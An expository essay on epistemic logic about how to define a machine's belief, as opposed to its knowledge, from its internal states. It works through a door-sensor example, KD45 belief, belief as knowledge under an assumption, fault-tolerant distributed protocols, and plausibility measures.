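# Defining belief, rather than knowledge, from the internal states of machines

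## Why knowledge over local states cannot describe a sincere false statement

Epistemic logic is the formal study of statements about knowledge and belief, such as "Ann knows that the shop is shut", and of what follows from them. It began among philosophers. Georg Henrik von Wright was working on it in the early 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka published the first book on the subject, *Knowledge and Belief*, in 1962. Economists and computer scientists later took it up and widened the notion of an agent, so that a robot, a database or a process in a computer network could count as one. In *Reasoning about Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) say that even a wire can count as an agent.

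The theory is attractive for machines because it defines knowledge using only the machine's internal state and the ways the whole system could behave. A machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with its present internal state. This definition works well for analysing network protocols, but it implies that whatever a machine knows is true, and machines make mistakes. A program with a broken sensor may report that a door is closed when the door is open. The program does not know that the door is closed, because the door is open, but it is not lying either if the report matches the way it takes things to be. In that case, we would ordinarily say that the program believes the door is closed, and defining belief requires more structure than the definition of knowledge supplies.

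### States, runs and the definition of knowledge

The usual setting is a formalism called interpreted systems. According to *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007), it arose independently in work by Parikh and Ramanujam, by Halpern and Moses, and by Rosenschein. The book by Fagin and colleagues then made it popular.

An agent's local state is all the information the agent has at a given moment, such as the values of its variables or the list of messages it has received. The environment's state contains everything else that matters about the world. The local states of all the agents and the environment's state together make up a global state. A run is one complete history of the system, defined as a function *r* that assigns a global state *r*(*m*) to each time *m* = 0, 1, 2, and so on. A point (*r*, *m*) is a run together with a time, and *r*ᵢ(*m*)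 is agent *i*'s local state at that point.

A system is a non-empty set of runs, which records every way the thing being modelled could behave. The theory needs no more than that. An interpreted system *I* = (*R*, π) consists of a set of runs *R* and a rule π that determines which basic facts, such as "the door is closed", are true in each global state. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that the designer or analyst chooses the set of runs, and that outside observers add π for their own convenience.

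Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if the agent has the same local state at both. Knowledge, written K, is truth at every point indistinguishable from the present one:

(*I*, *r*, *m*) ⊨ Kᵢφ if and only if (*I*, *r*′, *m*′) ⊨ φ for every point (*r*′, *m*′) of *I* with *r*′ᵢ(*m*′) = *r*ᵢ(*m*).

The sign ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true at the point on its left. Agents know only truths. To prove this, suppose that Kᵢφ holds at (*r*, *m*). Then φ holds at every point indistinguishable from (*r*, *m*). Every point is indistinguishable from itself, so φ holds at (*r*, *m*).

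Having the same local state is also a symmetric and transitive relation, which gives K the rest of the logic S5. An agent knows the logical consequences of what it knows, and it knows whether it knows any given statement. In *‘Interpreted Systems’ and Epistemic Logic*, Sergot (2008) describes K as a bird's-eye notion, in which an outside observer attributes knowledge of φ to the agent when the agent's local state carries enough information to settle φ, whether or not the agent has worked φ out.

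The definition is useful in cases like the bit-transmission problem, a standard example in distributed systems. A sender wants to get one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over an unreliable line. It sends the bit repeatedly until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver does nothing until it has the bit, then sends acknowledgements forever. Sergot's version has six reachable global states, three for each value of the bit, and the receiver never holds a 0 in a state where the sender started with a 1. So a receiver that holds a 0 knows that the bit is 0, and a sender that has the acknowledgement knows that the receiver knows the bit.

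All of this assumes that the line may lose messages but never alters them. If it could flip a bit, there would be a possible state in which the sender has a 1 and the receiver has a 0, so a receiver holding a 0 would no longer know the sender's bit.

### The door example

A machine has one sensor pointed at a door, which is either closed or open. The sensor either works or is faulty, and a faulty sensor reports the opposite of the truth. The machine's local state consists only of the reading, and the machine prints "the door is closed" whenever the reading is "closed". To leave time out of the example, we assume that the door and the sensor never change and that the reading is there from the start, so each run stays in a single global state. There are four runs, one for each combination of door and sensor.

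| Run | Door | Sensor | Reading (local state) | What the machine prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | closed | works | "closed" | "the door is closed" (true) |
| *r*₂ | closed | faulty | "open" | nothing |
| *r*₃ | open | works | "open" | nothing |
| *r*₄ | open | faulty | "closed" | "the door is closed" (false) |

The sincere false statement occurs in *r*₄. The machine gets the same reading as in *r*₁ and does exactly the same thing, but in *r*₄ the door is open.

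The machine cannot distinguish *r*₁ from *r*₄, because the reading is the same in both, and the same is true of *r*₂ and *r*₃. Each pair contains one run with the door closed and one with it open, so K(closed) and K(open) are both false in all four runs. Even in *r*₁, where the door is closed, the sensor works and the machine prints the truth, the machine does not know that the door is closed, because it has the same local state in *r*₄, where the door is open. In general, if a fact is false at even one point where the agent has a certain local state, the agent does not know that fact at any point where it has that state.

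When the reading is "closed", the machine knows that "the door is closed if and only if the sensor works", because this holds in both *r*₁ and *r*₄. It also knows that it does not know whether the door is closed, by negative introspection in S5. So, described in terms of K, whenever the machine prints a statement, it knows that it does not know the statement to be true. This would be a fair description of someone bluffing, but it seems a poor description of a simple device that passes on its reading.

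Fagin and colleagues discuss a database that answers a query with "yes" if it knows the fact, "no" if it knows the negation, and "I don't know" otherwise. A door machine that followed this rule would always answer "I don't know", even if its sensor worked, as long as the model included the possibility of a faulty one.

A second machine, designed to deceive, could have the same sensor and local states but print "the door is closed" whenever the reading is "open". In *r*₃ the door is open, the sensor works, the reading is correct, and the machine prints a falsehood. We would like to call this a lie and the first machine's output in *r*₄ an honest error, but knowledge doesn't distinguish them, because K(closed) and K(open) are false in both cases. With this sensor, neither machine ever knows that the door is open, so neither can lie in the plainest sense of stating what one knows to be false.

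The two machines' knowledge differs in one way. The first, in *r*₄, knows that the door is closed only if the sensor works, while the second, in *r*₃, knows that the door is closed only if the sensor is faulty. This difference would be enough to tell the error from the lie if the model marked a working sensor as the normal case. But indistinguishability only groups *r*₁ with *r*₄, without marking either as more normal.

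Adding information to the local state does not help. If the first machine's local state also included the true condition of the sensor, the machine would have a different local state in each of the four runs. It would then know in *r*₄ that the door was open, and if it still printed "the door is closed", the statement would no longer be sincere.

### Deleting the faulty runs

The analyst chooses which runs to include, and so can leave out *r*₂ and *r*₄, the runs with a faulty sensor. The reading "closed" then occurs only in *r*₁, so K(closed) is true there, and K(open) is true in *r*₃ for the same reason. Fagin and colleagues restrict the runs in this way to model a database with prior information about the world. If some fact *p* must be true, they keep only the runs in which it is, and the database then knows everything that follows from *p* and the facts it has received.

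The smaller system leaves out *r*₄, the run with the error, so it describes a machine that never makes a mistake. K has a truth value only at points of the system, and the smaller system has no point at which the door is open and the reading is "closed". We therefore can't ask in it what the machine knows when its sensor fails. The larger system includes that case, but in it the machine never knows anything about the door.

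We want to evaluate belief in *r*₄ by considering only the runs without a fault. We can define belief along these lines, using either an assumption that the agent makes or an ordering of the runs by plausibility. Either way, the model needs something besides the runs and the local states.

### Belief with a relation of its own

Fagin and colleagues run into the same problem with their database and mention a remedy in passing. A second agent, the Teller, supplies the database with facts. The Teller's state includes a set of descriptions of the world that it considers possible. When modeling knowledge, this set must include the true description. Without this requirement, the Teller can have false beliefs and pass them on. To model this, they advise replacing indistinguishability with a relation that corresponds to belief.

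The general framework for this is possible-worlds semantics. It has a set of worlds (here, the four runs will do) and an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds that the agent considers possible there. Write *x* → *y* if *y* is accessible from *x*. Then Bφ, "the agent believes φ", is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. K is the special case in which the accessible points are the indistinguishable ones. Other relations give attitudes with other properties, and the usual choice for belief is the logic KD45. Its axioms, as Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, list them, are the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and these four:

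- Distribution: Bφ ∧ B(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ Bψ. The agent believes what follows from its beliefs.
- Consistency: ¬B(*false*). The agent does not believe a contradiction.
- Positive introspection: Bφ ⇒ BBφ.
- Negative introspection: ¬Bφ ⇒ B¬Bφ.

There are also two rules of inference: from φ and φ ⇒ ψ infer ψ, and from φ infer Bφ. The second applies only to theorems of the logic, not to facts that happen to be true. S5 has the axiom Kφ ⇒ φ where KD45 has the weaker consistency axiom. Friedman and Halpern drop the stronger axiom because belief is defeasible, meaning that an agent may have to give up a belief when it learns more.

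Distribution holds whatever the accessibility relation looks like. The other three axioms each match a condition on its shape.

- Serial: every world has at least one world accessible from it. A world with none would make every formula believed for want of a counterexample, contradictions included.
- Transitive: if *x* → *y* and *y* → *z*, then *x* → *z*. Any world two steps away is then also one step away, so whatever the agent believes at *x* it also believes at each world accessible from *x*. That is positive introspection.
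- Euclidean: if *x* → *y* and *x* → *z*, then *y* → *z*. Suppose that the agent fails to believe φ at *x* because φ is false at some accessible world *z*. Every other world accessible from *x* has access to *z* as well, so the agent fails to believe φ there too. That is negative introspection.

KD45 is sound and complete for structures that meet the three conditions, meaning its axioms and rules prove exactly the formulas true at every world of every such structure. If the relation is also reflexive, so that every world is accessible from itself, the two-line proof works again and the logic becomes S5.

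For the door machine, the following relation will serve:

*r*₁ → *r*₁, *r*₄ → *r*₁, *r*₂ → *r*₃, *r*₃ → *r*₃.

Every run has exactly one arrow leaving it, so the relation is serial. Every arrow leads to a run whose only arrow loops back to itself, so the relation is also transitive and Euclidean. It is not reflexive, because *r*₂ and *r*₄ lack loops. In *r*₄ the only accessible run is *r*₁, where the door is closed. B(closed) is therefore true in *r*₄ even though the door is open there, so the machine has a false belief. The same belief is correct in *r*₁. The machine believes in all four runs that its sensor works, and is wrong in two of them.

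The relation also distinguishes the error in *r*₄, where the first machine prints "the door is closed" and believes it, from the lie in *r*₃, where the second machine prints the same words while B(open) is true.

Nobody read the arrows off the machine, and they could also be drawn the other way, from *r*₁ and *r*₄ to *r*₄, and from *r*₂ and *r*₃ to *r*₂. This relation is also serial, transitive and Euclidean. Under it, a machine with the reading "closed" believes that its sensor is faulty and the door is open. The first machine is now the liar and the second the honest one, although neither machine has changed.

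Nine accessibility relations are possible even if the machine's beliefs depend only on the reading and the machine is never wrong about the reading. For each of the two readings, the accessible runs can be the one with a working sensor, the one with a faulty sensor, or both. All nine relations satisfy KD45, and one of them is indistinguishability itself. The axioms therefore constrain the form of the machine's beliefs but don't determine what it believes about the door.

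### What "computationally grounded" means

Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory of agency, meaning a formal theory of agents and attitudes such as belief, computationally grounded if it can be interpreted in terms of some concrete computational model. Wooldridge regarded this requirement as essential for anyone who claims that such a theory expresses properties of real multi-agent systems. A KD45 relation drawn by hand meets every formal condition on belief but fails this requirement, because no feature of the machine's program or memory corresponds to the arrow from *r*₄ to *r*₁.

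In 2003, van der Hoek and Wooldridge criticized logics of belief, desire and intention, which give each attitude its own accessibility relation. As quoted in Alechina and Logan's *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, they called possible-worlds semantics "generally ungrounded", meaning that there is usually no precise relationship between the abstract relations and any concrete computational model.

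Their worry was partly practical. Model checking automatically tests whether a formula holds in a model of a system, and to test a formula about belief, a tool needs the belief relation. Without a known way to derive that relation from the agent's program, the tool cannot test the formula. Given the door machine's code and a description of its sensor, a tool could list the runs and compute which share a reading, but it could not compute that *r*₄ leads to *r*₁ and not the reverse.

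Model checkers can verify formulas that use K. A standard test case is the dining cryptographers protocol, in which a group at dinner learns whether one of its members paid the bill, but not which one. Lomuscio and Penczek report that model checkers can verify what the participants know for eight or more cryptographers, in models of about 10³⁶ states.

Ungrounded relations may be as serious a problem in theory as in practice. Sergot reports that a common criticism of modal logic in computer science is that no one has a clear idea what the accessibility relation is supposed to represent. Sergot adds that this leaves completeness theorems "more or less useless". One can prove that KD45 captures all the serial, transitive and Euclidean relations without learning anything about a particular computer.

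The remedy he describes is to work in the opposite direction, beginning with a structure that directly represents the computer system and only then interpreting the logical language on it. Interpreted systems are his main example. Their local states can be arrays of program variables, so one can check whether two local states are the same by comparing the arrays. On the usual view this makes K grounded, though Alechina and Logan dispute even that.

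The obvious justification for the arrow from *r*₄ to *r*₁ is that sensors mostly work, but neither the reading nor the list of four runs contains that information. It is a claim about how often certain runs occur, or about what the machine's designer took for granted. The claim is probably true, and a modeller who relies on it is not being arbitrary.

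## Belief as knowledge under an assumption

Philosophers long defined knowledge as belief that is both true and justified. Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, instead start with knowledge and define belief as what an agent knows relative to an assumption, which may be false. The idea goes back to a conference paper of the same title by Shoham and Moses (1989). The door machine doesn't know that the door is closed, but when its reading is "closed", it knows that if the sensor works, the door is closed. On this view, its belief that the door is closed is just that conditional knowledge.

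### The definition and its logic

Choose a formula A as the assumption. The agent believes φ relative to A if it knows that A implies φ:

Bφ = K(A ⇒ φ)

Bφ holds at a point exactly when φ holds at every point that is indistinguishable from it and where A is true. This resembles deleting the faulty runs, but they stay in the system, so we can still ask what the agent believes in them.

Most of the usual properties of belief follow from the fact that K obeys S5.

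- Closure under consequence: suppose the agent believes φ and believes φ ⇒ ψ. Then it knows A ⇒ φ and A ⇒ (φ ⇒ ψ). Together these imply A ⇒ ψ, and an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, so it believes ψ.
- Positive introspection: Bφ is itself a statement about what the agent knows. If it is true, the agent knows that it is true. Whatever an agent knows outright it also knows under the assumption A, so BBφ holds.
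- Negative introspection: if Bφ is false, the agent fails to know A ⇒ φ, and it knows that it fails to know this. So it knows, and therefore believes, that it does not believe φ.

Unlike knowledge, belief defined this way can be false. An agent that believes φ knows A ⇒ φ, so A ⇒ φ is true at the present point, and φ is true there if A is. The agent can therefore have a false belief only at a point where its assumption A is false. It cannot tell when this happens, because it always believes A (it knows that A implies A). It also believes that each of its beliefs is true.

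In the door example, let A be "the sensor works". The sensor reads "closed" in runs *r*₁ and *r*₄, but of these two it works only in *r*₁, where the door is closed. So in both runs the machine believes that the door is closed, rightly in *r*₁ and wrongly in *r*₄. Likewise, it believes in *r*₂ and *r*₃ that the door is open, and it is wrong in *r*₂. The first hand-drawn accessibility relation gave the same beliefs, which still separate the honest error from the lie, but now a single formula generates all the arrows.

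### When the agent knows that the assumption is false

KD45 also requires that an agent never believe a contradiction. With the definition above, B(*false*) means K(A ⇒ *false*), which is the same as K¬A. So the agent's beliefs are consistent unless it knows that A is false, in which case it believes everything.

Moses and Shoham offer two variants of the definition, which differ from it only in this case. Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, gives the exact forms:

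B₁φ = K(A ⇒ φ)

B₂φ = K(A ⇒ φ) ∧ (K¬A ⇒ Kφ)

B₃φ = K(A ⇒ φ) ∧ ¬K¬A

To see how they differ, suppose the door machine has a warning light that comes on only when the sensor is faulty, though it may miss some faults. In a new run *r*₅, the door is open, the sensor is faulty, the reading is "closed" and the light is on. If no other run has this combination of reading and light, the machine knows in *r*₅ that its sensor is faulty. It also knows that the door is open, since a faulty sensor reports the opposite of the truth.

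| Definition | What the machine believes in *r*₅ | Can the agent ever believe a contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ | everything, including that the door is closed and that it is open | yes, when it knows that A is false |
| B₂ | exactly what it knows, including that the door is open | no |
| B₃ | nothing, not even that the door is open or closed | no |

The last column follows from substituting *false* for φ. B₂(*false*) requires K¬A and therefore K(*false*), which is impossible because agents know only truths. B₃(*false*) is also impossible because it requires both K¬A and its negation.

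B₃ achieves consistency, but an agent that knows its assumption to be false no longer believes even the theorems of logic, and negative introspection fails. In *r*₅, for example, the machine doesn't believe that the door is open, and it doesn't believe that it lacks this belief. B₂ satisfies all of KD45. It requires a belief to be true at every indistinguishable point where A holds, or at every indistinguishable point if A holds at none of them, so there is always at least one point to check. For a machine that can detect its own faults, B₂ seems the best of the three.

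Aucher objects to all of these definitions because each reduces to knowledge, K, when the assumption A is a trivial truth such as "the door is open or not open". He takes belief under a trivial assumption to be ordinary, unconditional belief, which would then be the same as knowledge, so he concludes that the definitions are untenable. I think the objection is weaker if each agent has one fixed, substantive A and its ordinary beliefs are its beliefs relative to that A. But on this account, an agent has no fallible beliefs until someone supplies an assumption that could be false.

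### Processors that may be faulty

Researchers in distributed computing were using the formula K(A ⇒ φ) before Moses and Shoham proposed it as an account of belief. They needed it to coordinate processors when some of them might be broken.

In *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge*, Moses and Tuttle (1987) study processors that exchange messages in rounds, with an upper limit on how many are faulty. A faulty processor follows its program but may fail to send or receive some messages. In one task, the distributed firing squad, an outside source sends "start" signals to some processors at unpredictable times. If a nonfaulty processor receives a signal, all nonfaulty processors must later "fire" in the same round. If no processor receives one, no nonfaulty processor may fire.

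To fire together, the nonfaulty processors need common knowledge that some processor received a signal. Roughly, each must know this, know that the others know it, and so on without end. But different processors are faulty in different runs, and a processor may be unable to tell whether it is faulty.

The obvious way to define "every nonfaulty processor knows φ" is to require Kᵢφ for each nonfaulty processor *i*. Suppose that *i* is nonfaulty and fires. It knows that it is firing, but it may not know that it is nonfaulty, so it may not know that a nonfaulty processor is firing. It does know that *if* it is nonfaulty, then a nonfaulty processor is firing. Moses and Tuttle therefore require something weaker of each nonfaulty processor:

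Kᵢ(*i* is nonfaulty ⇒ φ)

The two definitions agree for a fixed group of processors, because each member knows that it belongs to the group. For the nonfaulty processors, only the weaker definition supports the proof that whenever one of them fires, they have common knowledge that some processor received a signal. Moses and Tuttle then use this result to write protocols in which processors test for this common knowledge and fire as soon as they have it. No other protocol fires earlier in any run, and in some cases theirs fires one round after the first signal.

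Moses and Tuttle describe this as knowledge, but Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, call the same formula belief and test it with a model checker called MCK. In a consensus protocol, agents must agree on one of their initial preferences even though some of them may crash or fail to send messages. Alpturer and colleagues checked several published protocols and found that in some of them, agents could decide earlier with the information they have. MCK could also synthesize protocols without this delay, at least for small numbers of agents.

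This partly answers the complaint that a tool cannot test a formula about belief unless someone gives it a belief relation. MCK doesn't need one here. The environment's state records which agents fail and how, so "*i* is nonfaulty" is true or false at every point, and MCK can compute Kᵢ from the local states.

### Hope

Byzantine failures are much worse than lost messages. A byzantine agent may depart from its program in any way, including by sending false messages, and its own records of what it has done and observed may be false. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) proves that where agents may be byzantine, no agent can ever know that a given event has occurred, because it cannot rule out that its whole record is fabricated, like the experiences of a brain in a vat. The door machine likewise cannot rule out that its one reading is false.

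The paper falls back on what an agent knows relative to its own correctness:

Bᵢφ = Kᵢ(correctᵢ ⇒ φ)

This describes what an agent can conclude from its own record, but a second notion is necessary to describe what it learns from someone else's message. Suppose that agent *b* should send the message φ only if it believes φ, and that agent *a* receives this message from *b*. Agent *a* cannot conclude that *b* believes φ, because *b* may be faulty. It can conclude only that if *b* is correct, then *b* believes φ. As *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) explains, the hope operator expresses exactly this:

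H_*b*φ = correct_*b* ⇒ B_*b*φ

An agent can form a belief from the hopes of enough other agents. Suppose that at most *f* agents are faulty, that φ is a fact that stays true once it is true, and that *a* receives the message φ from *f* + 1 different agents. At least one of the senders is correct. That sender believes φ, and a correct agent's beliefs are true, so φ is true. This argument assumes that *a* really received the messages, which is guaranteed only if *a* is itself correct. So *a* believes φ, in the sense of B, but does not know φ. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* cites a more general result by Schlögl and Schmid, in which the information passes along chains of agents and *f* + 1 chains with no agent in common are enough.

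Hope itself isn't a good model of mistaken belief, because it is defined so that a faulty agent hopes everything. If we count the sensor as part of the door machine, then in *r*₄ the machine hopes both that the door is closed and that it is open, but believes only that it is closed. Van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets show in *A New Hope* that the logic of hope is KB4, the logic of symmetric and transitive accessibility relations, in which they can define a faulty agent as one that hopes for a contradiction. They also note that KB4 has an axiom that would rule out consistent but false beliefs, which we need for the door machine.

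For a correct agent, hope and belief coincide. An agent always knows what it believes, but it may not know what it hopes, because it may not know whether it is correct. It can therefore act on its beliefs in a way that it cannot act on its hopes.

van Ditmarsch and colleagues identify their belief operator with the first of Moses and Shoham's three definitions. It has the same defect, since an agent that finds out it is faulty believes everything, and they accordingly classify it as K45, which is KD45 without the consistency axiom. Such cases do arise. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) mentions that agents can sometimes know that they are faulty, and it extends the logic to agents that become correct again after a repair. In earlier versions, a faulty agent stayed faulty for good.

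The assumption can also concern something other than the agent's own correctness. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) deals with agents that call one another to pass on secrets, where a call may transmit a secret wrongly. What an agent knows depends on an assumed upper limit on the number of errors, which the paper first sets at one and then generalizes to *f*. The resulting knowledge operators obey KB4 but not S5. An agent can hold the correct value of another agent's secret without knowing that it is correct. The paper uses "belief" as shorthand for the values that an agent holds, so its language cannot express that an agent believes an arbitrary formula.

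### Assuming that others function correctly

An agent may also rely on the correctness of other agents. Lomuscio and Sergot formalized this in *Extending interpreted systems with some deontic concepts*. A deontic interpreted system is an interpreted system that divides each agent's local states into those in which the agent functions correctly and those in which it doesn't ("deontic" refers to what ought to be the case). The formula K̂ᵢʲφ means that *i* knows φ on the assumption that *j* is functioning correctly. It is true at a point if φ holds at every point that *i* cannot distinguish from that one and at which *j* is in a correct state. Governatori, Lomuscio and Sergot (2003) mention communication and security as areas where the operator could be useful.

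Suppose that the receiver in the bit-transmission problem can malfunction by sending acknowledgements before it has received the bit. A sender that gets an acknowledgement then does not know that the receiver knows the bit. But it does know this on the assumption that the receiver is working correctly, because a correct receiver sends acknowledgements only after it has received the bit.

We can describe the door machine in the same way by treating the sensor as a second agent with two local states, "working" and "faulty". In *r*₄, the machine knows that the door is closed under the assumption that the sensor is working.

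The fault shows up in the sensor's local state and not in the machine's, which matters because an agent always knows its own local state. If the machine's state revealed whether the machine was functioning correctly, and A were "this machine is functioning correctly", the machine would always know whether A was true. When A was true, its beliefs would all be knowledge. When A was false, it would know this, and would believe everything, only what it knew, or nothing, depending on the definition. So it could never hold a false belief while its beliefs were consistent. On this account, an agent can make an ordinary mistake only if its local state does not determine whether its assumption is true.

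### Where the assumption comes from

Moses and Shoham claim several advantages for their approach. The definitions are short and add nothing to the logic of knowledge. They also claim that belief is grounded in the same way as knowledge, because it reduces to knowledge.

This is convincing for the distributed protocols. Engineers write down what each process should do before anyone asks what the process believes. A process is correct in a run if it has followed its instructions, so "process *i* is correct" is true or false at each point regardless of what anyone thinks the process believes. Two analysts with the same protocol and the same description of possible failures should arrive at the same assumption, and so attribute the same beliefs to the processes.

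The approach requires no new operator, but it does require a fact for A to express. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that correctness cannot be defined in terms of knowledge. Two models can match in every other basic fact and in everything the agents know, yet differ in whether some agent is correct, so no formula built from K and those other facts can distinguish them. The model of the door could express "the sensor works" only because its runs already recorded the sensor's condition.

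A more serious worry is that the choice of A determines how the machine's beliefs relate to its reading. If A is "the sensor is faulty", the machine believes the opposite of its reading. If A is "the door is closed", the machine believes that the door is closed whatever the reading. Each of the nine accessibility relations possible for the door machine corresponds to some choice of A.

Any belief relation can be expressed as knowledge under an assumption if it depends only on the agent's local state and leads only to points that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. Let A be true at exactly the points to which the relation leads. Then K(A ⇒ φ) is true exactly where the relation makes the agent believe φ. The definition alone therefore excludes almost nothing that the KD45 axioms allow, and it replaces the choice of a relation with the choice of a formula. Friedman and Halpern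 prove that this kind of belief is a special case of their own plausibility-based belief. They also observe that Moses and Shoham focus on what an assumption implies, not on how the agent obtained it.

The natural reply is that a specification people can check can settle the choice. If the door sensor's data sheet specifies that the output is "closed" when the door is closed, then "the sensor works" has a definite meaning, and someone who proposes "the sensor is faulty" as the assumption of correct functioning has misread the data sheet. There is no such document that could show an accessibility relation drawn by hand to be wrong.

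I think this reply is good but incomplete, because a specification may cover more than the machine relies on. Suppose the building's rules require a porter to keep the door closed at night, and the door machine has a clock. Assuming the porter does this, the machine knows every night that the door is closed, even when its reading is "open". This is a legitimate statement in a deontic interpreted system, but it would be strange to say that the machine believes the door is closed, since nothing in its program concerns the porter. So someone still has to decide which parts of the specification to assume.

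Under this definition, a machine's beliefs depend on its specification as well as its internal states. Suppose a manufacturer sold the same sensor with two data sheets, one of which reversed the meaning of the outputs. Two physically identical machines whose sensors came with different data sheets would then have opposite beliefs in the same situation. This may satisfy an engineer who wants to know which component is to blame for a failure, but it is less satisfactory for anyone who hoped to find the belief in the machine itself. A system with no written specification would need a substitute, perhaps based on the process of evolution or training that produced it.

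Even a well-chosen assumption gives little guidance once the agent discovers that it is false. Suppose the door machine has two sensors, one much more reliable than the other, and A is "both sensors work". If the readings disagree, the machine knows that A is false. Under B₂ it falls back on its knowledge that exactly one sensor is faulty and has no belief about the door. We would expect it to trust the better sensor. Changing A to "the better sensor works" gives this result, but the original assumption gives no reason to prefer that replacement to "the worse sensor works". Choosing between them requires a model that specifies which failures are more plausible.

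## Belief as truth in the most plausible runs

Friedman and Halpern develop a general theory of belief from rankings of possibilities, like the ranking of failures that the machine with two door sensors needs. They keep the runs, the local states and the definition of knowledge, and add a measure of how plausible different sets of possibilities are. An agent believes a statement if it knows that the statement is more plausible than its negation.

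### Plausibility measures

A probability measure gives every set of possible worlds a number between 0 and 1. A plausibility measure, written Pl, also gives every set a value, but the values can come from any partially ordered collection with a lowest member ⊥ and a highest member ⊤. Some pairs of values may be incomparable. If *W* is the set of all worlds, Pl must satisfy these conditions:

- Pl(∅) = ⊥ and Pl(*W*) = ⊤.
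- If *A* is a subset of *B*, then Pl(*A*) ≤ Pl(*B*).

The probability of the union of two disjoint sets is the sum of their separate probabilities. Plausibility measures don't have to follow this rule, so the notion covers much more than probability.

One plausibility measure comes from ranking worlds by how surprising they are, an idea that goes back to Spohn. A ranking κ gives each world a rank of 0, 1, 2 and so on, or ∞, where 0 means unsurprising. At least one world must have rank 0. A set is as surprising as its least surprising member, so κ(*A*) is the minimum of the ranks in *A*. To get a plausibility measure, we reverse the order, so that lower ranks are more plausible and ∞ corresponds to ⊥.

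Another instance is a preference order, which ranks some worlds as more normal than others but, unlike a ranking, can leave two worlds uncompared. Friedman and Halpern extend the order to sets of worlds by counting a set *B* as at least as plausible as a set *A* if each world in *A* either belongs to *B* or is less normal than some world in *B*.

### The definition of belief

Write φ ⇝ ψ for "given φ, ψ is plausible". This holds if φ ∧ ψ is more plausible than φ ∧ ¬ψ. It also holds trivially if φ has plausibility ⊥. Each agent has a plausibility measure at each point of the system, and belief is

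Bφ = K(*true* ⇝ φ)

Leaving aside the trivial case, an agent believes φ if φ is more plausible than ¬φ at every point the agent cannot distinguish from the present one.

For the door machine, suppose runs with a working sensor have rank 0 and runs with a faulty one have rank 1, whatever the state of the door. When the reading is "closed", the machine can rule out every run except *r*₁, which has rank 0, and *r*₄, which has rank 1. The door is closed in *r*₁, the less surprising of the two, so the machine believes that it is closed. It also believes this in *r*₄, where the belief is false.

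We already got this result by assuming that the sensor works. The ranking does better when the assumption fails. With two sensors, let the rank be 0 if both work, 1 if only the worse one is faulty, 2 if only the better one is faulty, and 3 if both are. Suppose the better sensor reads "closed" and the worse one reads "open". Exactly one of them is faulty, which leaves two runs:

- The door is closed and the worse sensor is faulty (rank 1).
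- The door is open and the better sensor is faulty (rank 2).

The machine believes that the door is closed. It no longer believes that both sensors work, but it doesn't need a backup assumption, because the ranking already orders the remaining runs.

### Which logic belief obeys

For some plausibility measures, it is too weak a standard for belief to require only that a statement be more plausible than its negation. Suppose exactly one of a device's three components is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. Components 1 and 2 each have a 2/3 probability of working, so for each, the statement that it works is more probable than its negation. But the probability that both work is only 1/3, so an agent using this probability measure would believe each statement but not their conjunction.

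Friedman and Halpern rule out such cases with a condition they call A2. For any three sets *A*, *B* and *C* with no members in common:

If Pl(*A* ∪ *B*) > Pl(*C*) and Pl(*A* ∪ *C*) > Pl(*B*), then Pl(*A*) > Pl(*B* ∪ *C*).

Suppose φ and ψ are each more plausible than their negations. Let *A* be the worlds where both are true, *B* the worlds where φ is true and ψ false, and *C* the worlds where φ is false. Then *A* ∪ *B* is the set of φ-worlds, so it is more plausible than *C*. The set *A* ∪ *C* contains all the ψ-worlds, while *B* contains only worlds where ψ is false, so *A* ∪ *C* is more plausible than *B*. By A2, *A* is more plausible than *B* ∪ *C*, so φ ∧ ψ is more plausible than its negation.

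The device with three components violates A2, since each of the three possible faults has probability 1/3. Rankings always satisfy A2, because if *A* ∪ *B* has a lower rank than *C*, and *A* ∪ *C* has a lower rank than *B*, then the lowest-ranked world in the three sets must be in *A*.

A companion condition, A3, requires the union of two sets with plausibility ⊥ to have plausibility ⊥ too. Friedman and Halpern call a measure qualitative if it satisfies both. They then add two conditions that connect plausibility to knowledge:

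- CONS (consistency): at each point, the agent's plausibility measure covers only points that the agent cannot distinguish from that one. An agent gives no plausibility to what it knows to be false.
- NORM (normality): ⊤ is greater than ⊥ at every point, so the agent never finds everything completely implausible.

They prove that these conditions yield three standard logics of belief in turn.

| Conditions on the measures | Logic of belief | What the logic includes |
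|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | K | closure under consequence |
| Qualitative, CONS | K45 | the same, with positive and negative introspection |
| Qualitative, CONS, NORM | KD45 | the same, with consistency |

(The logic called K is unrelated to the knowledge operator.) In each case the axioms are sound and complete.

Soundness is easy to check. As with belief under an assumption, Bφ is a statement about what the agent knows, so the agent knows whether it believes φ. Under CONS it also believes whatever it knows, so both positive and negative introspection hold. Its beliefs are consistent because it could believe a contradiction only if the whole space had plausibility ⊥, which NORM excludes.

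Two principles in this argument, Bφ ⇒ KBφ and Kφ ⇒ Bφ, are the axioms Kraus and Lehmann proposed to link knowledge with belief. They argued that an agent should know what it believes and believe what it knows. They gave the agent two separate accessibility relations and restricted how these could interact. Friedman and Halpern prove that qualitative measures with CONS and NORM make exactly the same formulas about knowledge and belief valid as Kraus and Lehmann's approach does.

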